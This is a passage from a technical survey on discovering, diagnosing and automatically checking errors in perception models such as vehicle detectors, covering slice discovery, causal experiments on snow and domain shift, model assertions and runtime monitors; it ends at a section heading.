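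Later methods change one or more of these steps. Liu and colleagues added vectors computed from the written X-ray report and from the metadata, which records details such as the viewing angle. *CB-SLICE* groups only the errors. It works with classifiers that first predict named features, such as "medium size", and then use these to predict the class. It overrides one feature at a time to find which ones affect the answer most, then groups the errors by the classifier's confidence in those features. The descriptions therefore use features that the classifier relies on.

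*GH-ESD* starts with descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A language model proposes these conditions using general knowledge and captions of the dataset's images. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as this score rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

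GH-ESD also scores each object separately, which suits detectors. If a detector misses one car out of ten in an image, marking the whole image as an error counts the nine cars it found as errors too. For faces partly hidden by objects, scoring single faces instead of whole images raised the share of correct matches among the top ten from 60% to 80%.

### How well the methods recover known failures

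To test a slice discovery method, researchers need errors whose pattern they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Each contained a planted weakness: a rare subclass, a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method identified more than 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the correct name first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

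The usual measure is precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. On the GH-ESD benchmark of 21 expert-defined kinds of detection error, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the best competing method 0.63. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false boxes (0.64). The researchers had replaced all the detectors' other errors with correct answers, so the search was easier than it would be in practice, where detectors also make unrelated errors.

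Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times, training a classifier on 1,000 X-rays and testing it on 300. The planted slice made up 20% of each test set.

| Information used for grouping | Misleading correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| None (all errors together) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

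Metadata worked best for the rare view because it records the view directly. For wrong labels, grouping by image was no better than leaving the errors ungrouped. But in one preliminary run, grouping only the misclassified X-rays more than doubled precision for every type of input except metadata alone.

CB-SLICE, which also groups only errors, scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on four sets of images when the two stages of the classifier trained together. The best competing method on each set scored between 0.50 and 0.86. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. On a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, where water birds are mostly on water and land birds mostly on land, Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 in *CB-SLICE* but 1.00 in GH-ESD's comparison. The difference may come from the validation images, which *CB-SLICE* took from the training set, where the backgrounds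 mostly match the birds.

Precision-at-10 also ignores false groups, because it counts only the group that best matches each true slice, so a method that returns thousands of groups has more chances to score well. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) addresses this by measuring both how many of the true slices a method finds and how many of the groups it returns are false.

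None of the failures planted in the tests of Domino or of Liu and colleagues' method involved video or degraded images, so the results don't show how well these methods detect domain shift or noisy inputs. In these studies, "noisy" refers to wrong labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, which rules out domain shift. A team that wants to find weaknesses on video has to run the search on labelled frames from its own camera.

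### Checking a description on new images

A convincing description of a group can be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to recognise an object. Some groups came from Domino, some from another program, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly.

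The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each description and found enough to test 136 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object's class in general. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The test images came from the same collection that the programs had searched, so these figures may be slightly too high.

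How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs' groups. Because the programs look for errors, they can return an unrepresentative sample of a category that the model handles no worse than others. Suppose a detector misses 5% of taxis (50 of 1,000) and 5% of all other cars. A program might return 20 of the missed taxis as a group. "Taxis" would then describe every image in the group, even though the detector misses taxis no more often than other cars.

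People also disagreed about the same images. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups and three different descriptions for 30%, so it may be worth testing several descriptions of the same group.

### Why a slice does not identify the cause

A confirmed slice shows that errors go together with some property, but the cause may be another property that usually accompanies it. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some of the X-rays taken from the front. The word that best distinguished the errors was "portable". Portable machines usually take X-rays from the front, so the word was a useful clue, but replacing the machines would not have corrected the labels.

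Yang and Bos faced the same problem when they investigated why lidar detectors did better in heavier snowfall. They sorted the recordings by how many laser points came from falling snowflakes, then removed those points and ran the detectors again. The cars, streets and sensor stayed the same, so any difference had to come from removing the points.

Removing the snowflakes from recordings made in northern Michigan, where the snowfall was heavy, raised average precision by a mean of 6.72%. It made almost no difference in Pitropov and colleagues' Canadian recordings, where the snowfall was lighter. Falling snow therefore harmed detection when it was dense enough. But accuracy was still higher in the recordings with heavier snowfall after the snowflakes were removed, so something else in them must have made the cars easier to find.

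That was probably the number of laser points on each car. It rose with snowfall in both datasets (a correlation of 0.82 in the Michigan recordings), while the distance to the cars showed no clear trend. In a statistical model that predicted which cars the detectors would find, the number of points and the distance together carried 40% to 50% of the weight, and snowfall carried less than 3%. The researchers' separate measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles suggest that snow lying on the cars probably added many of these points. Some snowflakes near a car may also have counted as part of it. This part of the study is correlational, though, because Yang and Bos didn't add or remove snow on the cars in these recordings.

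Their results cast doubt on an earlier report, *Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions* (2024). According to Yang and Bos, it found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow, but it combined four datasets recorded with different sensors. Combining datasets this way can mislead. Suppose sensor A finds 90% of cars and sensor B finds 45%, whatever the weather. If A's dataset has 900 cars in clear weather and 100 in snow, and B's has 100 in clear weather and 900 in snow, the two sensors together find 85.5% of the cars in clear weather and 49.5% in snow. Snow would seem to reduce detection by 42%, although it affects neither sensor.

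Yang and Bos did not reanalyse the earlier data, so the drop may still be partly real. Their result applies only to lidar, since the extra laser reflections don't help a camera.

### Experiments that separate the causes

CB-SLICE can give a clue about the cause without a further experiment. In a test where a classifier had to add two digits, 90% of the training images with two ones were red. For images with two ones that were not red, the classifier often recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum. This suggests that the errors arose because the training data had few images with two ones in other colours. In another group of errors, the classifier misread a 3 as a 2, which could have any of several causes. Most detectors don't predict named features such as these digits, so they need one of the following experiments.

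A team can test a suspected cause by changing only that factor while the scene stays the same. If wiping the lens makes the detector find a car it missed a moment earlier, the dirt caused the miss. In recorded images, the team can remove snowflakes or noise with software, as Yang and Bos did. Adding artificial blur to a clean image, as corruption benchmarks do, shows that blur can cause a miss, but not that it caused the misses seen in use.

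**Retraining with added examples of the suspected case** can test whether its absence caused the mistakes. If adding snow-covered cars to the training set greatly improves detection of other snow-covered cars, the cause was probably a missing case. But if the added images come from the same camera as the test images, some of the gain may come from the detector learning about that camera. Training a second version with the same number of extra images of snow-free cars from that camera shows how much. Both versions should use the same training settings and be trained several times, because results vary between runs.

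GH-ESD tested a repair by giving extra weight to images that probably showed a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and the mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on images of bicycles reached only 28.6. But the weighted version also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) five times as high, which may explain part of the difference. GH-ESD also reported accuracy for all bicycles rather than for the partly hidden ones, so the result doesn't establish that those bicycles caused the low score.

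**Comparing the same object in a photograph and in video.** Kalogeiton and colleagues matched the training sets of photographs and video, but a team can also compare the input directly. The team photographs a parked car from the video camera's position and shrinks the photograph so that the car covers as many pixels as it does in the video. If the detector finds the car in the photograph but misses it in the video frame, the difference must come from how the video camera records and stores images. Compression could be the cause, so the team should also save some frames uncompressed.

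| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the lens or removing noise from the image restores the detection | Noisy input |
| Training on snow-covered cars helps much more than training on snow-free cars from the same camera | Missing case |
| The detector finds the car in a photograph but not in a video frame, even uncompressed | Domain shift |
| Training on any images from the camera helps about equally | Domain shift |
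| None of these changes makes a difference | Wrong labels, lost information or another cause |

The causes can also act together. A detector may miss a snow-covered car only when the image is blurred, so either a sharper image or better training data could correct the error.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a detector trained on photographs monitors a car park through a video camera. The team labels one frame for each of 2,000 different cars in January and finds that the detector missed 300 of them, or 15%. To find slices where the detector misses more cars, the team tests 40 properties on a random half of the cars and keeps the other half to check the results. Four properties appear to affect the miss rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference in miss rate at least as large as the one observed if the property had no effect.

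| Property | Missed in first half | p-value | Missed in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in snow | 36 of 60 (60%) | Below 0.000001 | 33 of 58 (57%) |
| Snow falling | 56 of 200 (28%) | Below 0.000001 | 55 of 205 (27%) |
| Red car | 19 of 80 (24%) | 0.022 | 11 of 78 (14%) |
| Estate car | 26 of 120 (22%) | 0.029 | 18 of 115 (16%) |

All four p-values are below 0.05, a common limit for a single test. But in 40 independent tests of properties that have no effect, an average of two would fall below this limit by chance, and the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. In the second half of the data, the miss rates for red cars and estate cars fall back to about the average, as expected if their earlier results were due to chance.

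Statistical corrections can remove such findings even without a second half. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so here a p-value must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and only the two snow properties pass. The correction limits the probability of even one false discovery. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) recommends this strictness where false discoveries are intolerable, as in approving a medical treatment. For exploratory searches, limiting the expected share of findings that are false is often better.

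The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the last rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/40 and accepts every property up to that rank. Here too, it accepts only the two snow properties, because the third p-value, 0.022, is above its limit of 0.00375.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) favours a third method, alpha-investing, for slice searches. It starts with a set amount of error probability, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery, so it works best if the most promising slices are tested first. None of these corrections helps if the team doesn't count the properties it tried and discarded.

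Cars are more likely to have snow on them while it is snowing, so the team next uses all 2,000 cars to separate these two remaining properties.

| | Snow falling | No snow falling |
|---|---|---|
| Car covered in snow | 42 of 70 missed (60%) | 27 of 48 missed (56%) |
| Car not covered | 69 of 335 missed (21%) | 162 of 1,547 missed (10%) |

The detector misses snow-covered cars much more often than uncovered ones, whether or not snow is falling. Snowfall roughly doubles the miss rate for uncovered cars but makes little difference for covered ones. The detector also misses 10% of uncovered cars when no snow is falling, and neither snow cover nor snowfall can explain those misses.

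The team starts with the 335 uncovered cars filmed in falling snow. For each parked car, it takes the median brightness of each pixel across 15 consecutive frames, which removes most of the moving flakes. The detector now finds 35 of the cars it had missed and misses 4 it had found, so the total missed falls from 69 to 38. If the change had no effect, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The same treatment makes almost no difference to frames without falling snow, so the improvement comes from removing the flakes rather than ordinary sensor noise, which points to noisy input as the cause.

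For the covered cars, the team retrains the detector in two ways and tests both versions and the original on 100 new covered cars. The original misses 57 of them. The version trained with 500 extra images of uncovered cars from the same camera misses 50, and the version trained with 500 extra images of covered cars misses 26. Most of the second version's improvement therefore comes from training on covered cars, which suggests that the cause is a missing training case.

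Finally, the team photographs 200 uncovered cars in clear air from the camera's position. The detector misses 21 of them in the video frames but 8 in the photographs reduced to the same size. It misses about as many in uncompressed frames as in the ordinary video, so the likely cause is domain shift.

The team can estimate how many of the 300 misses each cause explains. If the detector had missed snow-covered cars at the same rate as uncovered cars in clear air, it would have made about 57 fewer misses. The same calculation for uncovered cars in falling snow gives 34 fewer. If the gap between video and photographs is the same for all cars, domain shift accounts for about 129 misses, and the remaining 80 would occur even in good photographs. Snow-covered cars have by far the highest miss rate, but training on frames from the camera could prevent more misses in this car park.

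## Writing a repeated error as an automatic check

The team in the car park needed 2,000 labelled cars and several experiments to find out why its detector missed some of them. Noticing such errors as they happen can take much less work. A parked car in plain view can't vanish for two frames and then return, so if its box does, the detector was wrong in at least one frame. This check needs no human labels, and it works whether blur, an unusual angle or a score near the threshold made the box disappear.

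In Kang and colleagues' model assertions, a developer writes code that describes how an error looks in a model's output, without knowing the error's cause or the right answer. The name comes from program assertions, which programmers have used since the 1940s. A program assertion states a condition that must be true at some point in a program, for example that a list isn't empty, and reports a fault if the condition is false. Unlike a failed program assertion, which normally proves a fault, a failed model assertion only makes an error likely. The workshop abstract *Debugging Machine Learning via Model Assertions* introduced model assertions with the example of cars that disappear and reappear in successive frames.

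Kang and colleagues had learned from conversations with companies and research groups why such checks might be useful. Deployed models process far more data than anyone can label. Kang and colleagues estimated that Tesla's cars would capture more than 100 times as many images in a day as the largest image dataset of the time contained. Large systems also have many developers, some of whom can't change every part. A developer who can't retrain the detector can still write a check on its boxes.

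### Inputs, outputs and the severity score

A model assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. A score of zero means that the function doesn't flag the output, which may still be wrong. The score may be 0 or 1, or a count, such as the number of cars that flickered in a frame. Only the order of the scores matters. A frame with a score of 4 is a better candidate for inspection than one with a score of 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as likely to contain an error.

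In Kang and colleagues' simplest example, a function compares the boxes from a lidar detector with those from a camera detector. It adds one to the score for each lidar box that overlaps no camera box. If the lidar detector returns five boxes and three of them overlap camera boxes, the score is 2. This short version checks only the lidar boxes, so a car that only the camera detects adds nothing to the score.

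Many checks have the same form, so Kang and colleagues' Python library, OMG, can generate them from three pieces of information:

- an identifier, which determines which outputs belong to the same thing
- attributes, which should stay the same for that thing
- a minimum duration T, below which the thing should neither appear nor disappear

In traffic video, the identifier is a number that the software gives to each new box and carries over from frame to frame. The object's class is an attribute. If the model labels a vehicle "car" in nine frames and "truck" in the tenth, the attribute check fails.

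The rule about T allows at most one change between present and absent in any period of T seconds. A car that drives into view changes once, which is allowed. A car that is present, absent and present again within T seconds changes twice, so the flicker check raises an alarm. The rule also covers the opposite case, a box that is present only briefly, which a second check called "appear" seems meant to catch.

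The Tempe crash shows how the choice of rule affects when a check flags an error. Uber's software changed the woman's class from vehicle to "other" 5.2 seconds before impact and back to vehicle at 4.2 seconds. A check that treats class as a fixed attribute would have flagged the first change, but it could also raise many false alarms, because a system may correct its first guess as an object comes closer. A check that requires the class to change back would have flagged the error a second later, on stronger evidence. Either check would have needed its own way of linking the detections, since Uber's software erased the object's history each time its class changed.

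### The flicker check on ten frames

Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* sketches a flicker check that covers about the last ten frames. It compares all the cars in two frames at once and checks for a gap only if none of them match, so it can miss a car that flickers while another stays in view. The version below avoids this by following each object separately. A track stores the last box of one object and the frame it came from. A track is free if no other box in the current frame has been assigned to it.

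```
for t in frames:
    forget every track with more than max_gap missed frames
    severity[t] = 0
    for box in boxes[t]:
        track = the free track whose last box overlaps this box most
        if there is one, and the overlap is at least 0.3:
            missed = t - track.last_frame - 1
            if missed > 0:
                severity[t] = severity[t] + 1
        else:
            track = a new track
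        track.last_box = box
        track.last_frame = t
```

Suppose two cars move to the right at 10 pixels per frame, and each has a box 100 pixels wide. Car A stays visible, but the detector misses it in frames 5 and 6. A lorry completely hides car B in frames 4 to 6. The developer has set max_gap to 5. The table gives the left edge of each box in pixels.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
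|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | missed | missed | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
| Car B | 400 | 410 | 420 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 460 | 470 | 480 | 490 |
| Severity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In neighbouring frames, the two boxes around a car are each 100 pixels wide. They share 90 pixels and together cover 110, so the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82, and the code links them. When car A returns in frame 7, its box has moved 30 pixels since frame 4. The overlap is 70/130, or 0.54, which is still enough to link the boxes. The code counts 7 − 4 − 1 = 2 missed frames and raises an alarm in frame 7, where the detector was right, although the errors are in frames 5 and 6. This delay doesn't matter to someone reviewing recorded video, but a system in a moving car can detect the gap only after it ends.

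Car B also sets off the alarm. Its box in frame 7 overlaps its previous box by 60/140, or 0.43, and the code counts three missed frames. But no car was visible in those frames, so the alarm is false. The developer can suppress it by making the check ignore gaps in which another box covers the missing car's expected position. The check would then also ignore some real errors, such as when the detector misses a car that is half-visible behind the lorry.

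The value of max_gap depends on what the rest of the system does when a car is missing. *Albireo* bridges no more than two consecutive misses, because it treats flicker as a brief interruption. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car, with a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses after that would lead to a collision. A check limited to gaps of two frames would raise no alarm in that case, and even one with a much higher limit would raise none until the detector found the car again.

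A higher limit also increases false alarms, since more cars will pass behind something in the time allowed. The linking rule limits the length of the gap too. After five missed frames, car A's box would have moved 60 pixels and the overlap would be only 0.25, so the code would treat car A as a new car. Comparing the new box with the car's estimated current position would allow longer gaps.

At two frames per second, the check doesn't work. If 30 frames per second is the normal rate, car A moves 150 pixels in half a second, more than the width of its box, so its boxes no longer overlap even when the detector finds it every time. A single missing frame also leaves a full second between the detections on either side, long enough for a real car to pass behind something and come out again. Kang and colleagues left the flicker check out of their driving experiment because their dataset, nuScenes,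 was only available to them at two frames per second.

### Checks for other kinds of output

Kang and colleagues wrote another check to catch a detector drawing several boxes around one vehicle. The check flags cases where three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. In one of their examples, the detector reported three trucks where there was only one. Two overlapping boxes would be weaker evidence, since one car often partly hides another. Even three vehicles could be in a line, so they call this scenario unlikely rather than impossible. They suggest using the highest confidence among the three boxes as a severity score.

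The camera and lidar check used in the driving experiment projects the lidar detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and compares them with the camera detector's boxes. If the boxes disagree, at least one detector is wrong, but the check doesn't determine which. In one example, the camera detector missed a car on the right, and the lidar detector predicted too large a box for a truck on the left.

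For heart recordings, the check raises an alarm when a classifier changes from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation. Suppose a classifier outputs normal rhythm for 12 seconds, atrial fibrillation for 8, and then normal rhythm again. The 8 seconds are too short to count under the guidelines, even if the classifier was right. The check therefore enforces a medical convention, unlike the flicker check, which relies on how cars behave.

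The television check came from a research group that had run face detection on more than ten years of news, at one frame every three seconds. Other models then labelled each face with a name, gender and hair colour. The group had been looking for errors by hand. News presenters rarely move much within a scene, so two faces in nearly the same place in the same scene should belong to the same person. The check groups such faces and raises an alarm if their names, genders or hair colours differ. If the model gives the presenter the same wrong name throughout the scene, the names match and the check misses the error.

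Kang and colleagues list other types of check that they didn't test. Two cameras with overlapping views should agree, as should two people who label the same image. Some checks change the input. Repainting a car shouldn't affect whether the detector finds it, and if software pastes a car into an empty street, the detector should return a box there. Pasting in snow-covered cars could expose a missing training case, but only if the developer had already thought of snow. Other checks cover the format of the input, for example that a yes-or-no field contains only 0 or 1.

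### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues tested six checks. For each one, they drew 50 alarms at random and inspected them by hand. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts with the exact binomial method.

| Check | Lines of code, without and with helper functions | Alarms with a wrong model output | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter's identity, gender and hair colour | 7 and 39 | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
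| Heart rhythm | 23 and 50 | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Flicker | 18 and 60 | 48 of 50 | 86% to 99.5% |
| Brief appearance | 18 and 35 | 44 of 50 | 76% to 95% |
| Three overlapping vehicles | 14 and 28 | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Camera against lidar | 11 and 28 | 49 of 50 | 89% to 99.9% |

Each check is at most 60 lines long, including shared code such as the overlap calculation. Their precision ranged from 88% to 100%, but 50 alarms are too few to rank them. The data are consistent with a true precision of either 80% or 95% for the brief-appearance check. The intervals are also calculated as if the alarms were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if several came from the same car.

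In the eight flicker and brief-appearance alarms where the detector was right, the linking was wrong, for instance because the software treated two cars as one. If linking errors count as errors, both checks have 100% precision. So none of the 50 flicker alarms came from a correctly linked car that had passed behind something. The footage showed one street at night, and a busier street with more lorries could give a different result.

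Precision also depends on how common errors are. The television group had supplied 50 hours of footage it already knew was problematic. Suppose a check catches half of all errors and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of correct outputs. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, 98% of its alarms are right. If only 0.1% are wrong, the figure falls to 33%.

The alarms included errors that a search for low confidence would miss. Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors from each of the three video checks and ranked them by confidence among all the detector's boxes. The errors ranked as high as the 94th percentile, so a reviewer who started with the least confident boxes would have to go through about 94% of them to reach such an error. The measure is indirect for flicker, because a missing box has no confidence score and the researchers used the average score of the boxes around the gap instead.

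### Errors that raise no alarm

A check can have high precision and still miss many errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how to evaluate a monitor as a classifier that accepts or rejects each output, and that can raise false alarms or miss errors. Kang and colleagues measured only the false alarms. To measure recall, the share of errors caught, they would have had to find all the model's errors, including those in frames where the check raised no alarm.

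One test ran an automatic check on human labels. Scale AI, a labelling company, drew 469 boxes on 1,000 frames of the street video. Every box was in the right place, but 32 had the wrong class. The check linked objects across frames and compared their labels, and it caught 4 of the 32 errors, or 12.5%. This figure applies only to that check and those labels. The check misses an object that has the same wrong label in every frame. It also misses an error on an object that was labelled only once, which may be common when the frames are selected at random.

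The camera and lidar check has a similar weakness, because it can't detect an error when both detectors miss the same object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. Both found 52.1% of the cars, only the camera detector found 5.3%, only the lidar detector found 19.6%, and neither found 23.0%. A check for disagreement can raise an alarm only for the 24.9% that one detector found and the other missed. On these figures, it would raise no alarm for nearly half of the cars that at least one detector missed, even if it matched every pair of boxes correctly.

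The two detectors also miss the same cars more often than chance would explain. The camera detector missed 42.6% of the cars and the lidar detector 28.3%. If these misses were independent, both would miss the same 12.1% of the cars, about half the actual share. One reason is that distant objects are hard for both to detect. Across all object types, both missed the same 5.2% of objects within 10 metres and the same 58.3% of those beyond 50 metres. These shares are specific to this experiment, because a stronger pair of detectors would miss fewer objects and Cao and colleagues counted a badly placed box as a miss.

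Both the camera and lidar detectors may miss a snow-covered car. If the camera detector never draws a box around the car, a check for flickering boxes can't catch the error. A lidar detector can help if snow affects it differently, as on the simulated roads where lidar detectors trained on summer scenes still found the roadside posts in winter. But if the lidar model has the same gap as the camera model, neither will detect the car, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

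The table matches the three causes with checks that could detect them. These matches are based on how the checks work, because nobody has sorted the checks' alarms by cause.

| Cause | Visible symptom | Usable check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift from photographs to video | A box vanishes and returns, or its class changes | Flicker, brief appearance, constant class | Cars that the detector misses, or gets wrong in the same way, in every frame |
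| Missing case, such as a snow-covered car | Usually no box at all | Camera against lidar, or pasting the object into test images | A second model with the same gap, and cases nobody thought to paste in |
| Brief noise, such as a snowflake near the lens | Short gaps in an object's track | Flicker | Objects that never return, and video with few frames per second |
| Lasting noise, such as fog or a dirty lens | Objects disappear at the same distance or in the same part of the image | Camera against lidar | Conditions that weaken both sensors |

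The table is less useful for working back from an alarm to its cause. Flicker may come from blur, or from a snow-covered car whose score is near the threshold, so the team still has to run the experiments in the previous section to find out which.

Some researchers look for signs of silent misses in the detector's internal values instead of its output. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a lidar detector had missed at least one road user in a strip of road 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle. The network receives statistics such as the averages and maxima of the detector's internal values over several frames. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss.

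When the best version of the network was set to catch half of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 23.9% of the frames without one. That is about 459 correct alarms and 1,219 false ones, a precision of 27%. When it was set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it flagged 75.9% of the frames without one, and precision fell to about 18%. Flagging frames at random would give a precision of 15%. Kang and colleagues' checks are far more precise because they raise an alarm only for errors with a clear outward sign, while this network had to find errors that often have no such sign.

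The same experiment is further evidence against relying on confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues ranked the frames by the detector's highest confidence score, treating low confidence as a warning. A frame with a miss ranked above a frame without one only 43.6% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because busy scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

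### Rules about time and the cost of running them

Kang and colleagues acknowledge three limits. First, a model assertion can't reveal bias in a training set, such as a lack of winter images, because it checks only what the model receives and returns. Second, some rules about time are awkward to write in the researchers' library, and they expected special-purpose languages to help. Third, they hadn't thoroughly tested whether the checks are fast enough for systems that must react immediately, such as a moving car.

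Other researchers have worked on the second limit by writing checks as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "in the previous frame". A program called a monitor evaluates the formula on each new frame. Older versions of the notation suit a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle. The number of objects a detector returns varies from frame to frame, so the formulas also need a way to refer to "every object" and "the same object as before". *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) compares several logics for such data and proposes its own.

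*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) expresses a flicker check as a formula. Every object with a confidence above 0.8 in the current frame must also have existed in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7, unless it is near the edge of the image. The edge exception prevents false alarms from cars that have just driven into view. The lower threshold for the previous frame prevents false alarms from small changes in confidence. A car whose score rises from 0.78 to 0.82 passes, but it would fail if both thresholds were 0.8.

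On the ten-frame timeline, the formula would fail for both cars in frame 7, assuming their scores are high enough. It would therefore give the same false alarm for the car behind the lorry, since that car reappears in the middle of the image. It would need no memory beyond one frame, but it couldn't distinguish a returning car from one the detector has found for the first time.

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Another rule in *PerceMon* is meant to require an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. As printed, the formula only requires the previous frame to contain at least one object that either is not the same one or has a sufficiently overlapping box. Any other car meets this condition, so the formula accepts a box that jumps across the whole image as long as a second car was in the previous frame. Applying the condition to every object in the previous frame,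 not just one, would correct the formula.

Search languages for recorded video have had a similar problem. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) presents STREM, a tool that finds sequences of frames matching a pattern, much as a text editor finds words. But the patterns treated each frame separately. According to *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026), a user of that version couldn't search for all frames in which the same pedestrian is present for five frames. A flicker check needs to follow the same object across frames in this way.

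Speed has been less of an obstacle, at least with few objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their monitor on a detector in a driving simulator. The flicker formula took an average of 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 0.54 milliseconds with ten. At 30 frames per second, each frame allows 33 milliseconds, so even the slower time uses under 2% of it. But going from five objects to ten made the check almost 40 times slower, so a crowded street could take much longer. They measured only the running time and didn't count how many alarms were right.

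*SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that checked 60 safety rules 85 times a second during a two-hour drive in a real vehicle, running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer. None of the about 612,000 rounds of checking finished late. The rules can also include probabilities. In one example, a vehicle was still close enough to its intended path, but its estimated chance of avoiding a collision in the next ten seconds had dropped to 94%, below the required 99%. These results show how fast the tool runs and what kinds of rules it can check, but not how many perception errors the rules would catch.

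All these formulas work only if the rule can be expressed in terms of boxes, classes and distances. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that this is difficult for a condition such as "the gripper is holding the object". A developer would have to train another model to recognise it, and that model would make errors too. The paper's method instead uses a pretrained network to convert example images and the current camera image into vectors. The condition holds if the current image's vector is close enough to that of one of the examples.

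Suppose a robot's gripper must always stay empty, and the largest permitted distance from the example images of an empty gripper is 0.409. In one of the paper's examples, the distances in four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each from the limit gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. Because the rule includes "always", the smallest margin determines the result. The monitor therefore raises an alarm in the fourth frame, where the margin is negative and the gripper has grasped the object.

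A developer can set the limit in two ways, both of which need labelled recordings. One is to choose the value with the best F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The other is to protect recall. For each of n recordings, the developer notes the largest distance at which the condition was still true, sorts these n values, and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 recordings and α = 0.1, that is the 18th smallest. The condition then has at least a 90% probability of being recognised throughout a new recording, if that recording comes from the same source as the old ones, with no domain shift.

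In a simple simulated navigation task, the first method gave F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 for single conditions. For reaching a goal, the second method raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the average F1 score was 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods that use such vectors. On the hardest of these tasks, sorting blocks, the score was only 0.593. On five recordings of real robots, the monitor averaged 0.813, while a small vision-language model from 2024, prompted with a description of the desired behaviour, averaged 0.390. The monitor also recognised the correct order of the steps in four of the five recordings.

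In the fifth, different steps of the task produced very similar vectors. Kapoor and colleagues call this a main limitation, because the monitor can only distinguish situations that the pretrained network distinguishes. Their tests also concern whether a robot completed a step, not whether a detector missed something. If the network gives a road with a snow-covered car almost the same vector as an empty road, a monitor built on it will miss the car just as the detector does.

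## Learning from existing data what an unlikely output looks like

Hand-written checks require someone to think of each error and write a rule for it. Their severity scores also aren't on a common scale. A flicker check may give one frame a score of 3 because three cars flickered, while an overlap check gives another frame 0.9, the confidence of a box. An auditor with time for only one frame can't tell from these scores which to inspect.

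Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) met both problems when they used model assertions in developing automated vehicles, as they describe in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*. Outside companies drew three-dimensional boxes around road users in short recordings, called scenes, and expert auditors then looked for missed objects. Auditing every scene cost too much, so the researchers built Fixy, which ranks possible errors for the auditors. The user names a measurable property, such as the volume of a box, and Fixy learns from existing labels which values are normal. The researchers call the resulting rules learned observation assertions.

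### How Fixy scores a track

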